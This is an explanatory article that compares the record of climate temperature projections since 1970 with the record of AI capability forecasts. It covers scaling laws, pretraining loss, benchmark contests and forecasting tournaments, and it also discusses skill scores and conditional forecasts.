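# Predicting Global Warming and Predicting AI Capabilities: Two Forecasting Records Compared

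## What do a climate projection and an AI capability forecast each claim?

A climate projection estimates how much the Earth will warm if greenhouse gas emissions follow a stated course. An AI capability forecast estimates what future AI systems will be able to do, usually based on how much computing power their developers are likely to use. Climate scientists have published temperature projections since 1970, and most of those published up to 2007 agreed with the warming that followed. AI forecasts have a shorter and more mixed record.

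Some AI developers nevertheless think that progress in their field has become predictable. Their evidence is scaling laws, which are smooth fitted curves that relate a model's error to its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this case in *The Adolescence of Technology*, the essay that Kahn (2026) reviewed in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. Amodei argues that public opinion swings between disappointment and excitement every few months while the systems' abilities improve steadily. *Can bigger-is-better 'scaling laws' keep AI improving forever?* quotes a rule of thumb from Sam Altman of OpenAI that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources put into it, so every tenfold increase in resources raises intelligence by about the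 same amount. If that rule holds, a forecaster who knew future spending would know roughly what the systems could do, much as a climate scientist who knew future emissions could work out the warming.

Critics reply that the curves measure the wrong thing. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI scaling myths* that scaling laws cover only how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Users care about new abilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the arrival of these follows no law. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made a similar point in November 2026, when OpenAI published the prediction error of its models since 2022. In a post that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on that scale.

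Both sides can be right, because they have different forecasts in mind.

### From emissions to temperature

A climate projection starts with an assumed path for future human emissions, based on guesses about population, land use and economic growth. Modellers then work out how much carbon dioxide and other gases the air will hold over that path. The definition in *IPCC vocabulary* (2023), a plain-language glossary, also starts with a climate model and an assumed amount of future human emissions.

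The next step is to calculate radiative forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, caused by greenhouse gases, aerosols (fine particles in the air) or other drivers. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *What Is a Climate Model and How Does It Work?*, lists changes in the mix of gases in the atmosphere and in incoming sunlight as typical sources. Either one makes the planet absorb more or less energy than it gives off until its temperature adjusts.

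The climate model calculates that adjustment. The first projections over time, in the early 1970s, came from simple energy-balance models. Most of these needed only a series of future carbon dioxide concentrations and an estimate of how sensitive the climate is to them. Later models simulate the whole planet's atmosphere, oceans, ice and land. A typical one contains enough code to fill 18,000 printed pages, according to *Q&A: How do climate models work?* (McSweeney and Hausfather, 2018). Both kinds calculate global mean surface temperature, the average temperature near the Earth's surface, which scientists usually give as a change from a baseline period.

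For gradual changes this last step comes close to a single line of arithmetic. The transient climate response, or TCR, is the warming reached at the moment carbon dioxide has doubled after a steady rise. A doubling adds about 3.7 watts per square metre of forcing, the value that Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, used when they checked old models against the thermometer record. So:

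warming ≈ TCR × (change in forcing ÷ 3.7)

With a TCR of 2°C and a rise in forcing of 1.85 watts per square metre, the formula gives 1°C of warming. It assumes that temperature rises in proportion to forcing, which holds when forcing changes slowly but not after a sudden change such as a volcanic eruption, because the temperature doesn't have time to respond fully.

To make a climate projection, modellers have to estimate how the Earth responds to forcing that nobody has yet observed, as *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) explains. A weather forecaster, by contrast, starts from today's atmosphere and steps it forward. A climate projection does not predict whether it will rain on a given day in 2050.

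### From money to effects in the world

The corresponding chain for AI starts with investment, which buys chips, data centres and electricity. These supply training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The research group Epoch AI set out the whole sequence in a report for Google DeepMind, *AI in 2030* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that growth continues, the largest models of 2030 will use about a thousand times the compute of the largest in 2025, on hardware costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

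A better training method gets more out of each operation. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a method becomes twice as efficient, the same number of operations counts as twice the effective compute.

Developers spend much of this compute on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The measure of success is pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". Take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every other word, and average the results. A probability of 0.9 contributes an error of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 contributes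 2.3, so lower is better. (Perplexity, a term common in this debate, is the same quantity on another scale: the exponential of the loss.)

The next step, from loss to downstream capability, is less direct. Downstream capability is what a model can do on tasks people care about, and pretraining supplies only some of it. A second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, and credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain.

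In the last link, capability affects the world through the decisions of firms, regulators and individual users. This link also feeds back to the first, because useful systems earn revenue, which justifies the next round of investment.

Forecasters understand some links of this chain better than others. Scott Alexander, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that they know how data centres work and what it costs to build them, are unsure how long researchers will keep finding ways around data shortages, and cannot explain why scaling laws hold. Human choices also enter at more points than they do in the climate chain. An AI forecaster who has fixed the spending must still account for the training methods researchers will invent, whereas physics determines the rest of a climate projection once the modeller has fixed the emissions path.

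### Conditional forecasts and ways to test them

A driver who tells passengers that the 200 kilometres to the coast will take two hours at 100 kilometres an hour is making a conditional forecast. "We'll be there by noon" is an unconditional one. If roadworks halve the car's speed and the passengers arrive after noon, the unconditional forecast has failed, but the conditional one is still correct.

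Climate scientists use "projection" to mean a forecast conditional on a stated path of inputs, such as emissions. In an unconditional prediction, the forecaster also predicts the inputs. In projections published in 1988, James Hansen's group at NASA ran one model on a high path (Scenario A), a middle path that the group thought perhaps the most plausible (Scenario B), and a low path that assumed drastic cuts in emissions (Scenario C). At most one of the three paths could come true, and the model could be sound even if none did. For this reason, Hausfather and colleagues separate errors in the model's physics from errors in the forcing that its makers assumed, and hold climate modellers responsible mainly for the physics. They argue that nobody can expect a climate modeller to foresee economic growth and technological change.

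AI forecasts can be conditional or unconditional, and often they aren't labeled as either. A scaling law is conditional because it predicts the loss for a given amount of compute. Epoch AI's report is also conditional, since it describes what would follow if present trends persist to 2030. A claim that AI will do a certain job by a certain year is unconditional, and it can fail because funding ran out, the method changed, or the forecaster misjudged what the job requires.

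In a hindcast, scientists run a model over a past period whose outcome they already know. ZME Science (2021) describes it as pretending to build the model some years ago and seeing whether it gets the intervening years right. This is a useful but weak check, because scientists tune some of a model's settings, and may tune them to the same past they then test against. An out-of-sample test uses only observations that played no part in building the forecast, and the cleanest kind compares a published forecast with what happens afterward.

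To grade the result, forecasters can use a skill score, which measures how much better a forecast did than a simple baseline:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the baseline)

A skill score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than the baseline. If the world warms by 0.18°C per decade, a projection of 0.20°C misses by 0.02 and a baseline of no change misses by 0.18, so the projection's skill is about 0.89. No change is a reasonable baseline for the climate models of the 1970s, but it would be far too easy to beat in AI, where systems improve every year. Epoch AI recommends extending the recent trend as the default forecast, so an AI forecaster shows skill by predicting more accurately than that trend.

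### Four things that "predicting AI" can mean

In the narrowest sense, predicting AI capabilities means predicting loss. Scaling laws predict loss for a given amount of compute, whereas the figures OpenAI released in November 2026 give loss by date for 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss in these figures fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A forecaster who had extended the earlier trend would have missed the change. Scaling laws may still have held, since compute may have grown faster or training methods improved faster. Raschka asks for the same losses plotted against training compute, which would come much closer to testing a forecast that is conditional on compute.

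Predicting AI capabilities can also mean predicting a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to test AI systems. Epoch AI holds that once systems begin to make progress on a benchmark, further scaling usually improves the score predictably. In 2025 it extrapolated that SWE-bench, a set of well-defined software problems, would be solved in 2026, and that the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath might follow as early as 2027. However, differences in training compute account for only part of the variation in scores between models, a little under half on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

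Two kinds of measure are designed to outlast any single test. One is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate such as 50%. The other is an index that combines many benchmarks. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Non-reasoning models have gained 6 points a year. A forecaster who extrapolates the index has to choose which of these rates to use.

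People outside the field usually want to know instead when AI will gain a particular ability, such as running a laboratory or doing any mental task a skilled person can. Emergent abilities make this hard to predict, because performance on them is near chance in smaller models and improves in larger ones without visible warning. While every model performs near chance, there is no trend to extrapolate, and Epoch AI concedes that it is then hard to tell how much more compute the first improvement will take. It also says that compute scaling cannot predict when general intelligence will arrive. Forecasters have still tried to estimate such dates. An earlier Epoch AI model estimates the probability, for each year, that someone will train a transformative system, based on investment, hardware prices, algorithmic progress and the estimated compute required. Epoch AI presents it as an illustration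 of what a well-informed extrapolator might conclude.

In its broadest sense, an AI capability forecast predicts social effects, the last step in the chain. Epoch AI notes that the medicines regulators will approve by 2030 are already in the pipeline, so even a very able AI would change little in drug development by then. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a spectrum of predictability that runs from coin tosses through car accidents to geopolitical events. Past experience is a highly reliable guide to coin tosses. Estimates for car accidents may differ by a fifth depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. For geopolitical events, analysts cannot even agree which past cases are comparable. Errors at any earlier step in the chain also carry over into forecasts of social effects. Frey and Osborne's influential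 2013 study of which jobs computers might take over assumed that a computer can do only what a programmer can spell out in rules. Deep learning overturned that assumption within a decade, according to a separate Epoch AI essay.

Of the four, loss is most like global mean temperature. Both are continuous quantities that average over very many small, erratic events, and both respond smoothly to an input that forecasters can measure. A named ability is more like a particular flood, and social effects are more like the damage from that flood.

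The likeness is only in form, though. Hausfather and colleagues also chose temperature because it has among the longest and most accurate records of any climate variable and largely determines the effects of climate change. Loss has a much shorter public record. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes it as a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and regards it as key to understanding progress in AI. He also names four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*: loss is hard to compare between companies, is detached from practical tests, does not reflect advances outside pretraining, and has an unknown lower limit. The second and third are directly relevant to the comparison with climate, because a forecaster could predict a future model's loss exactly and still not know what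 the model will be able to do.

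## How well did early climate models predict later warming?

In the first systematic review of old climate projections, Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures that followed. Ten matched the observed warming, and 14 did after the group adjusted for wrong assumptions about future greenhouse gases and other drivers of the climate.

The observations used to evaluate the early models ended in 2017, when critics usually complained that models projected too much warming. After the heat of 2023 to 2026, some scientists argue that the leading projections are too low.

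### Seventeen projections and the thermometer record

The group searched for papers from before the early 1990s that gave a series of future temperatures and the carbon dioxide concentrations it was based on. Eleven papers, containing 14 projections, qualified. The other three are the headline projections from the 1990, 1995 and 2001 reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The group also graded the IPCC's 2007 projection but left it out of the main analysis, because ten years of observations were too few to distinguish the warming from natural variation.

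Each comparison ran from the year the projection was published to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came sooner, so the modellers could not have tuned their models to the temperatures used to test them. Hausfather and colleagues used five temperature records, which differ slightly, and called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero.

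Of the seven projections that failed this test, four had too much warming and three too little, and the group found no systematic bias. The worst was a 1971 projection by Rasool and Schneider, with a skill score of 0.19. Their calculation left out some of the sunlight that water vapour absorbs, among other things. Schneider identified the problems in 1975, and his 1981 projection with Thompson scored 0.76.

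### Separating the physics from the assumed emissions

In eight of the 17 projections, radiative forcing rose clearly faster or more slowly than it did in reality. To grade the physics separately, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much each model warmed per unit of forcing, and expressed the result as an implied transient climate response:

implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT ÷ ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing from human causes, and F₂ₓ is the 3.7 watts per square metre that a doubling of carbon dioxide adds.

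For each projection, the group reconstructed the forcing that the modellers had assumed, using published formulas where possible and otherwise reading values off printed graphs. They fitted a straight line to temperature against forcing and multiplied its slope, in degrees per watt per square metre, by 3.7 to get the model's implied TCR. They calculated the observed value in the same way. Because nobody has directly measured total past forcing, they paired each of 1,000 estimates of it with each of the five temperature records, which gave 5,000 versions of the observed value.

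If a modeller projected 1.0°C of warming from a forcing increase of 2.0 watts per square metre, and the world then warmed by 0.75°C on an increase of 1.5, the projected warming would be a third too high. But the implied transient climate response (TCR) would be 1.85°C in both cases, so the error would come from the modeller's emissions assumptions rather than the physics.

By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations. However, the correction adds uncertainty because scientists do not know the true forcing well. Gavin Schmidt, a co-author of the study, acknowledges this in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) and names aerosols as the main reason. Wider error bars make it easier for a projection to count as consistent with observations. The skill score of Syukuro Manabe's 1970 projection ranges from 0.57 to 0.99 for temperature over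 time, and from −0.11 to 0.94 once forcing is included. The projection counts as consistent on both measures, but the second result is much weaker evidence of its accuracy. The correction also did not improve average skill, which was 0.69 by both measures.

### Hansen's Scenario B

James Hansen presented his warming projections to the US Congress in 1988, and critics still cite them as a failure. His middle scenario, Scenario B, overestimated the warming from 1988 to 2017 by about 54%.

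The scenario's forcing also rose 27% faster than the central estimate of actual forcing. The excess came from methane and from halocarbons, a family of industrial gases that trap heat. Hansen's group assumed that halocarbon emissions would keep growing, but governments restricted them under the Montreal Protocol. Carbon dioxide did not contribute to the excess. Hausfather (2017), in *How well have climate models projected global warming?*, puts the scenario's concentration for 2016 at 401 parts per million, against a measured 404.

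Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so the model still warmed roughly a fifth more than the Earth did per unit of forcing. Incorrect assumptions about greenhouse gases explain only a little over half of the overshoot. The remaining gap is within the uncertainty of the observations, so Scenario B passes the second test, and its skill rises from 0.48 to 0.79.

Two things probably explain much of the remaining difference. Hansen's model had a climate sensitivity of 4.2°C, compared with the IPCC's best estimate of 3°C. Climate sensitivity is the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide once the oceans have finished warming in response, and it is larger than the TCR. The comparison also makes models look about 7% too warm, because it uses air temperature everywhere for the models, while the observational records use water temperature at sea.

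Hausfather's 2017 article gives a smaller overshoot for Scenario B, about 30%, than the out-of-sample error of 54%. The 30% figure covers 1970 to 2016, including 18 years that had already passed when Hansen published.

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, objected in the comments under Schmidt's post that the 1988 forecast had predicted too much warming. He did not blame Hansen for failing to foresee energy use or technology. But he thought either Scenario A or Scenario B was a fair match for actual emissions, and observed temperatures were lower than both scenarios projected. He also argued that the projections of 1988, 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2007 could not all be right, since they disagreed with one another.

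The first point is correct about the temperatures Hansen published. The second is weaker, because projections that assume different emissions should disagree, but it does reveal a limit of the test. A few decades of warming can show that a model is roughly right without showing which of two quite different sensitivities is correct. Hansen's model had a sensitivity of 4.2°C and the IPCC's 1990 projection used 2.5°C, yet both count as consistent with observations.

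### Right answers from cancelling errors

Several 1970s models predicted temperatures well because two errors offset each other. Their makers assumed that the air warms fully as soon as carbon dioxide rises, but the ocean takes up heat and delays the warming, so the models warmed too much for a given forcing. The modellers also counted only carbon dioxide, so their forcing was somewhat low.

J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection is the clearest example of how a skill score can depend on the measure used. It scores 0.91 on temperature alone, the second-highest of all the projections, but 0.41 on warming per unit of forcing.

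Wallace Broecker of Columbia University made a more famous forecast in 1975, when most scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades. He wrote that within a decade or so the cooling would give way to pronounced warming caused by carbon dioxide, and it did. His projection to 2010 has a skill of 0.85. But his model left out the ocean's delaying effect on warming, and he expected 424 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2016, 20 more than the actual figure. In 2017 he published an article titled *When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons*.

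John Sawyer of the UK's Met Office did well on both measures. In 1972 he projected 0.6°C of warming between 1969 and 2000, and different temperature records show 0.51 to 0.56°C. Schmidt thinks even this was partly luck.

Luck does not explain the whole record, because the physics got better over time. The seven projections from the 1970s have an average skill of 0.62 on warming per unit of forcing, and the ten later ones average 0.75. The improvement does not show up in temperature alone, where the averages are 0.72 and 0.69.

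The scores below, from Hausfather and colleagues, show how much the two measures can differ. The last two columns give the uncertainty range of each score.

| Projection | Period tested | Skill: temperature over time | Skill: temperature per unit of forcing | Range: over time | Range: per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.69 to 0.99 | −0.26 to 0.90 |
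| Rasool and Schneider 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.16 to 0.25 | 0.28 to 0.59 |
| Sawyer 1972 | 1972–2000 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.49 to 0.99 | 0.43 to 0.98 |
| Broecker 1975 | 1975–2010 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 to 0.98 | 0.31 to 0.97 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A | 1988–2017 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.01 to 0.68 | 0.63 to 0.98 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario B | 1988–2017 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.08 to 0.77 | 0.41 to 0.98 |
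| Hansen 1988, Scenario C | 1988–2017 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.48 to 0.89 | −0.46 to 0.84 |
| IPCC 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.29 to 0.87 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| IPCC 2001 | 2001–2017 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.15 to 0.98 | −0.13 to 0.98 |

Scenario C does worse after the correction because its forcing stays roughly constant after 2000, and the straight-line method doesn't work when forcing changes so little.

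### How hard was the test?

In the early 1970s, no change was a reasonable forecast to test models against, since there was no recent warming to extrapolate. It later became much easier to beat. The world warmed at a fairly steady 0.18°C per decade between 1970 and 2012, so by 2001 anyone could have predicted the later warming closely by extending the trend of the previous 30 years, without using any physics.

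The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict on a projection. If the world warms by 0.18°C per decade, a projection of 0.20°C scores 0.89 against a baseline of no change. It scores −1 against a baseline that extends an earlier trend of 0.17°C, because its error is twice as large. The early projections were made before there was a clear warming trend to extend, so they are stronger evidence that physics improved the forecasts, even though their physics was cruder.

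The 17 projections also amount to fewer than 17 independent tests. Three come from Hansen's 1988 paper and two from a 1981 paper by his group. All 17 cover overlapping years, so one stretch of unusual weather in the Pacific would affect many of the scores.

Scientists at the oil company Exxon, later ExxonMobil, also recorded projections of global warming. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes graded those recorded between 1977 and 2003. They judged 63 to 83% of them accurate and found an average projected warming of 0.20°C per decade, about the same as in academic and government projections. Exxon's record is not fully independent confirmation, because its scientists relied on the same physics as everyone else and took some of the projections from outside research. It does count against the suspicion that modellers exaggerated warming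 for their own ends, since an oil company had no reason to do so.

### The record up to late 2026

Global temperature set a record in 2024, the first year more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level. On November 3, 2026, *State of the climate* (Hausfather, 2026), an analysis for the website Carbon Brief, projected that 2026 would average about 1.52°C above that level across six temperature datasets, with a 67% chance of being warmer than 2024. An exceptionally strong El Niño was under way. During El Niño, the warm phase of a recurring pattern in the tropical Pacific, the ocean releases heat into the air.

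*The first month above 2C* (Hausfather, 2026) reports that November then averaged 2.05°C above the pre-industrial level in ERA5, a European dataset. The previous monthly record, set in December 2023, was 1.77°C. Other datasets may put November slightly below 2°C.

However, a single month is a poor test of a climate projection. The long-term trend stood at about 1.48°C in November, and El Niño and other short-lived influences added the rest. The peak months of earlier big El Niños were 0.35 to 0.45°C above the trend at the time, and this one was 0.59°C above. Projections describe the trend and the typical size of such swings, but they cannot show when a particular El Niño will occur.

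NPR's *'Crazy' November record heat hit levels not expected until the 2030s* (2026) reports a comparison by Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University, who checked when each of 45 climate models from about seven years ago would have its first month at 2°C of warming. The midpoint was 2034. The first such month came eight years earlier, but during what is probably the strongest El Niño on record, and an early spike is weaker evidence of a fault in the models than an early trend would be.

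### Has warming outrun the projections?

The warming trend has steepened. Hausfather's *How not to detect warming acceleration* (2026) fits a line with one bend to annual temperatures and finds a rate of 0.18°C per decade from 1970 to 2012 and 0.35°C per decade from 2012 to 2025. Climate scientists disagree about whether the increase is more than chance, whether models predicted it, and what caused it.

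The evidence on the first of these disputes has shifted quickly. Beaulieu and colleagues reported in 2024 that no surge in warming was detectable in data up to 2023. Michael Mann, a climate scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, cited a study with that conclusion against Hansen in Salon's *A recent report finds climate change is accelerating faster than predicted* (2025). Hansen answered that a straight-line fit showed warming twice as fast since 2010. In 2026 Foster and Rahmstorf also found no significant acceleration in the raw data, but they detected one with 98% confidence after subtracting the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun. Hausfather ran the same test on raw data up to 2025 and got a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

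Acceleration is hard to confirm partly because an apparent change in the warming rate can easily arise by chance. In another 2026 paper, Jin and Pu tried every dividing year from 1980 to 2015, kept the one with the greatest contrast between the warming rates before and after it, and reported a significant doubling of the rate. Hausfather agrees that warming has sped up but rejects the method. He generated 5,000 artificial temperature records that warm at a constant rate and applied the same procedure to them. It detected an acceleration in 22 to 34% of them, whereas a sound test should do so in no more than 5%.

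Hausfather's *Why the recent 'acceleration' in global warming is what scientists expect* (2024) describes the speed-up as broadly in line with the newest models and with the IPCC's latest assessment. Climate scientists writing on the blog RealClimate (2024) compared Hansen's projection to 2050 with the average of the newest models, leaving out those with an implausible transient climate response (TCR), and could barely tell the two apart. A later RealClimate post adds that the observed record falls entirely within the spread of these models.

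A wide spread of model results can contain many different outcomes, though, and in *2026 On Track for Warmest Year* (2026), Hansen warns against treating the "fog of all model results" as a probability distribution for the real world. *Comparing climate models with observations*, another of Hausfather's analyses, finds that older generations of models reproduce the warming since 1970 better, while the newest generation does better on the last two decades. The models that best match the recent speed-up therefore lack a long record of successful prediction.

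Hansen disagrees mainly about the cause. *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year* (Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues, 2026) argues for a climate sensitivity of 4 to 5°C. One reason is that recent studies estimate that the last ice age was 6 to 7°C colder than the present, rather than the roughly 4°C scientists had long assumed. Another involves aerosols, which cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds. The IPCC's best estimate is that this cooling hardly changed between 1970 and 2005, but Hansen and colleagues think it grew by about 0.5 watts per square metre as pollution spread into cleaner air, where it affects clouds more.

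The TCR implied by observed warming depends on how aerosol cooling changed. Greenhouse gas forcing grew by about 0.45 watts per square metre per decade. If aerosol cooling stayed constant, warming of 0.18°C per decade implies a TCR of 3.7 × 0.18 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.5°C. On Hansen's account, growing aerosol cooling reduced the net increase in forcing to about 0.3 watts per square metre per decade, and the same warming implies a TCR of 2.2°C. A model that matched the first figure would be too insensitive if the second were correct. Because nobody measured how aerosol cooling changed, the count of 14 successes out of 17 depends partly on an assumption about it.

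In April 2026, Hansen's group forecast that the year would be the hottest on record. Hausfather put the chance at 27% in early June and 32% at the end of July, then raised it to 67% in November. In December 2025, Hansen had forecast about 1.7°C of warming for 2027, while Hausfather expected 1.57°C. Hausfather has since raised his forecast to 1.7°C.

In *Why Hansen may end up being right about 2026* (2026, republished by Skeptical Science), Hausfather credits Hansen with forecasting a record earlier and more confidently, but says this does not settle the argument. Hansen's forecast was for NASA's dataset alone, in which a record was always more likely than in the six-dataset average. Hausfather's own method uses only the past trend, the state of El Niño and the temperatures of the year so far. It gives the same figure for 2027 as Hansen's without any assumption about aerosols or climate sensitivity,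 so a very hot year or two cannot show that Hansen's explanation is right. Hausfather considers a sensitivity of about 3.5°C most likely and notes that Hansen's value is within the IPCC's very likely range of 2 to 5°C.

Better evidence may come from the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the heat it radiates to space. According to Hausfather's figures for Carbon Brief, it rose from around 0.5 watts per square metre in the 2000s to around 1.25 over the past decade. Both sides accept that it has at least doubled. Hansen and colleagues give two causes for the rise. They argue that declining aerosol pollution has made forcing grow at least twice as fast as it did between 1970 and 2005, and that clouds reflect less sunlight as the world warms. The 2020 review tested models only on surface temperature, so a model could do well and still misjudge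 how much heat the planet is storing.

Hausfather expects measurements of this imbalance, and of temperatures in the years after the El Niño, to show which explanation is right. The practical difference between them over the next two decades is fairly small. He calculates that the 20-year average will reach 2°C in about 2047 if warming continues at the average rate of the past 30 years, 0.28°C per decade, and in about 2043 if it continues at the current rate of 0.34°C.

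## How well have AI capability forecasts done?

Forecasters have underestimated progress in AI more often than they have overestimated it. In a 2021 contest and a 2022 tournament, they expected much lower scores on standard tests than AI systems later achieved. Forecasts for the end of 2025, most made about a year ahead, were much closer on test scores, but the same forecasters expected only about half the revenue that AI companies reached. In 2026 AI systems solved two famous mathematical problems. A year earlier, the median expert on a large panel had put the chance that AI would solve even one such problem by 2030 at 20%.

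The evidence comes from surveys, contests and scenarios with different participants, questions and grading rules, so it doesn't produce a single figure like the climate models' 14 out of 17.

### Surveys of AI researchers and early yearly predictions

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, 352 researchers collectively gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061. The 2022 survey produced almost the same date, 2060. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, 2,778 researchers gave 2047, 13 years earlier than the previous survey.

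Nobody can check those dates yet, but they clearly depend on how the question is worded. The 2023 survey's forecast for when machines would be able to take over every human occupation, which sounds like much the same event, was 2116. Some narrower forecasts can already be checked. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to match pupils at writing high-school essays by about 2026, and chatbots were writing passable ones by early 2023.

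The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has a longer run of forecasts with deadlines. Since 2018, each edition has ended with up to ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its authors grade a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. They attribute the misses mainly to timing. For example, they predicted in 2023 that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. Nobody had done so by the deadline, but it happened later.

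The forecasters grade their own predictions, and they deliberately choose unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover. Without a baseline for how often such events happen, their 48% success rate can't be converted into a skill score.

### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prize money. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, became standard measures of language models. MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level.

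The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 30, 2022, and 52% by 2025. On the closing day of the first round, Google published results for Minerva, a model that scored 50.3%. Progress that the forecasters expected to take almost four years had taken less than one. On MMLU they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Their forecasts were more accurate on the other two benchmarks, which tested computer vision. Progress was slightly faster than expected on recognising actions in videos and slightly slower on resisting images designed to fool the system.

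The prizes were small, about $80 per person for each benchmark, and Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record, to forecast the MATH score for 2026. Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

The size of the miss also depended heavily on the date. Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50% in one step, so if the round had closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have been a few points too high. Unlike a temperature record averaged over decades, a benchmark record changes only when somebody publishes a better result, and one paper can account for a whole year's change.

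Forecasters did better in the second year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) graded his own forecasts from July 2022 alongside those of others. By June 2023, scores had reached 69.6% on MATH, the 41st percentile of his forecast, and 86.4% on MMLU, the 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than him. Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again far too low.

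Steinhardt had also written down his reasons, so he could check whether his reasoning had been correct. He had expected gains from larger models and from better ways of getting a model to reason step by step, and both occurred. But he had overlooked that newer models would be trained on more data, and that a record-breaking model might be worse than its predecessor in some respect. GPT-4, which set the new MATH record, was trained on a much smaller amount of specialised mathematical text in its final training than Minerva. These two oversights pushed his forecast in opposite directions, much as the missing ocean and missing gases did in the climate models of the 1970s, though on a smaller scale.

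### The 2022 tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament comes closest to a direct comparison, because the same participants forecast both AI and climate technology. Its 169 participants included specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biological risks, as well as superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions.

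Four of those outcomes concerned what AI systems could do. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
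| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad is the hardest mathematics contest for school pupils, and AI systems reached gold-medal standard there in July 2025.

One unlikely outcome does not prove a forecast wrong, since events with a 10% chance should happen a tenth of the time. Four in a row is much stronger evidence, though weaker than four independent outcomes would be. The same advances in language models raised all the scores, so a forecaster who misjudged those advances would get every question wrong.

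The participants were too optimistic about two climate technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. They were further off on direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the industry captured only 0.01 million. The experts missed by more than the superforecasters on both technologies, although they did better on AI.

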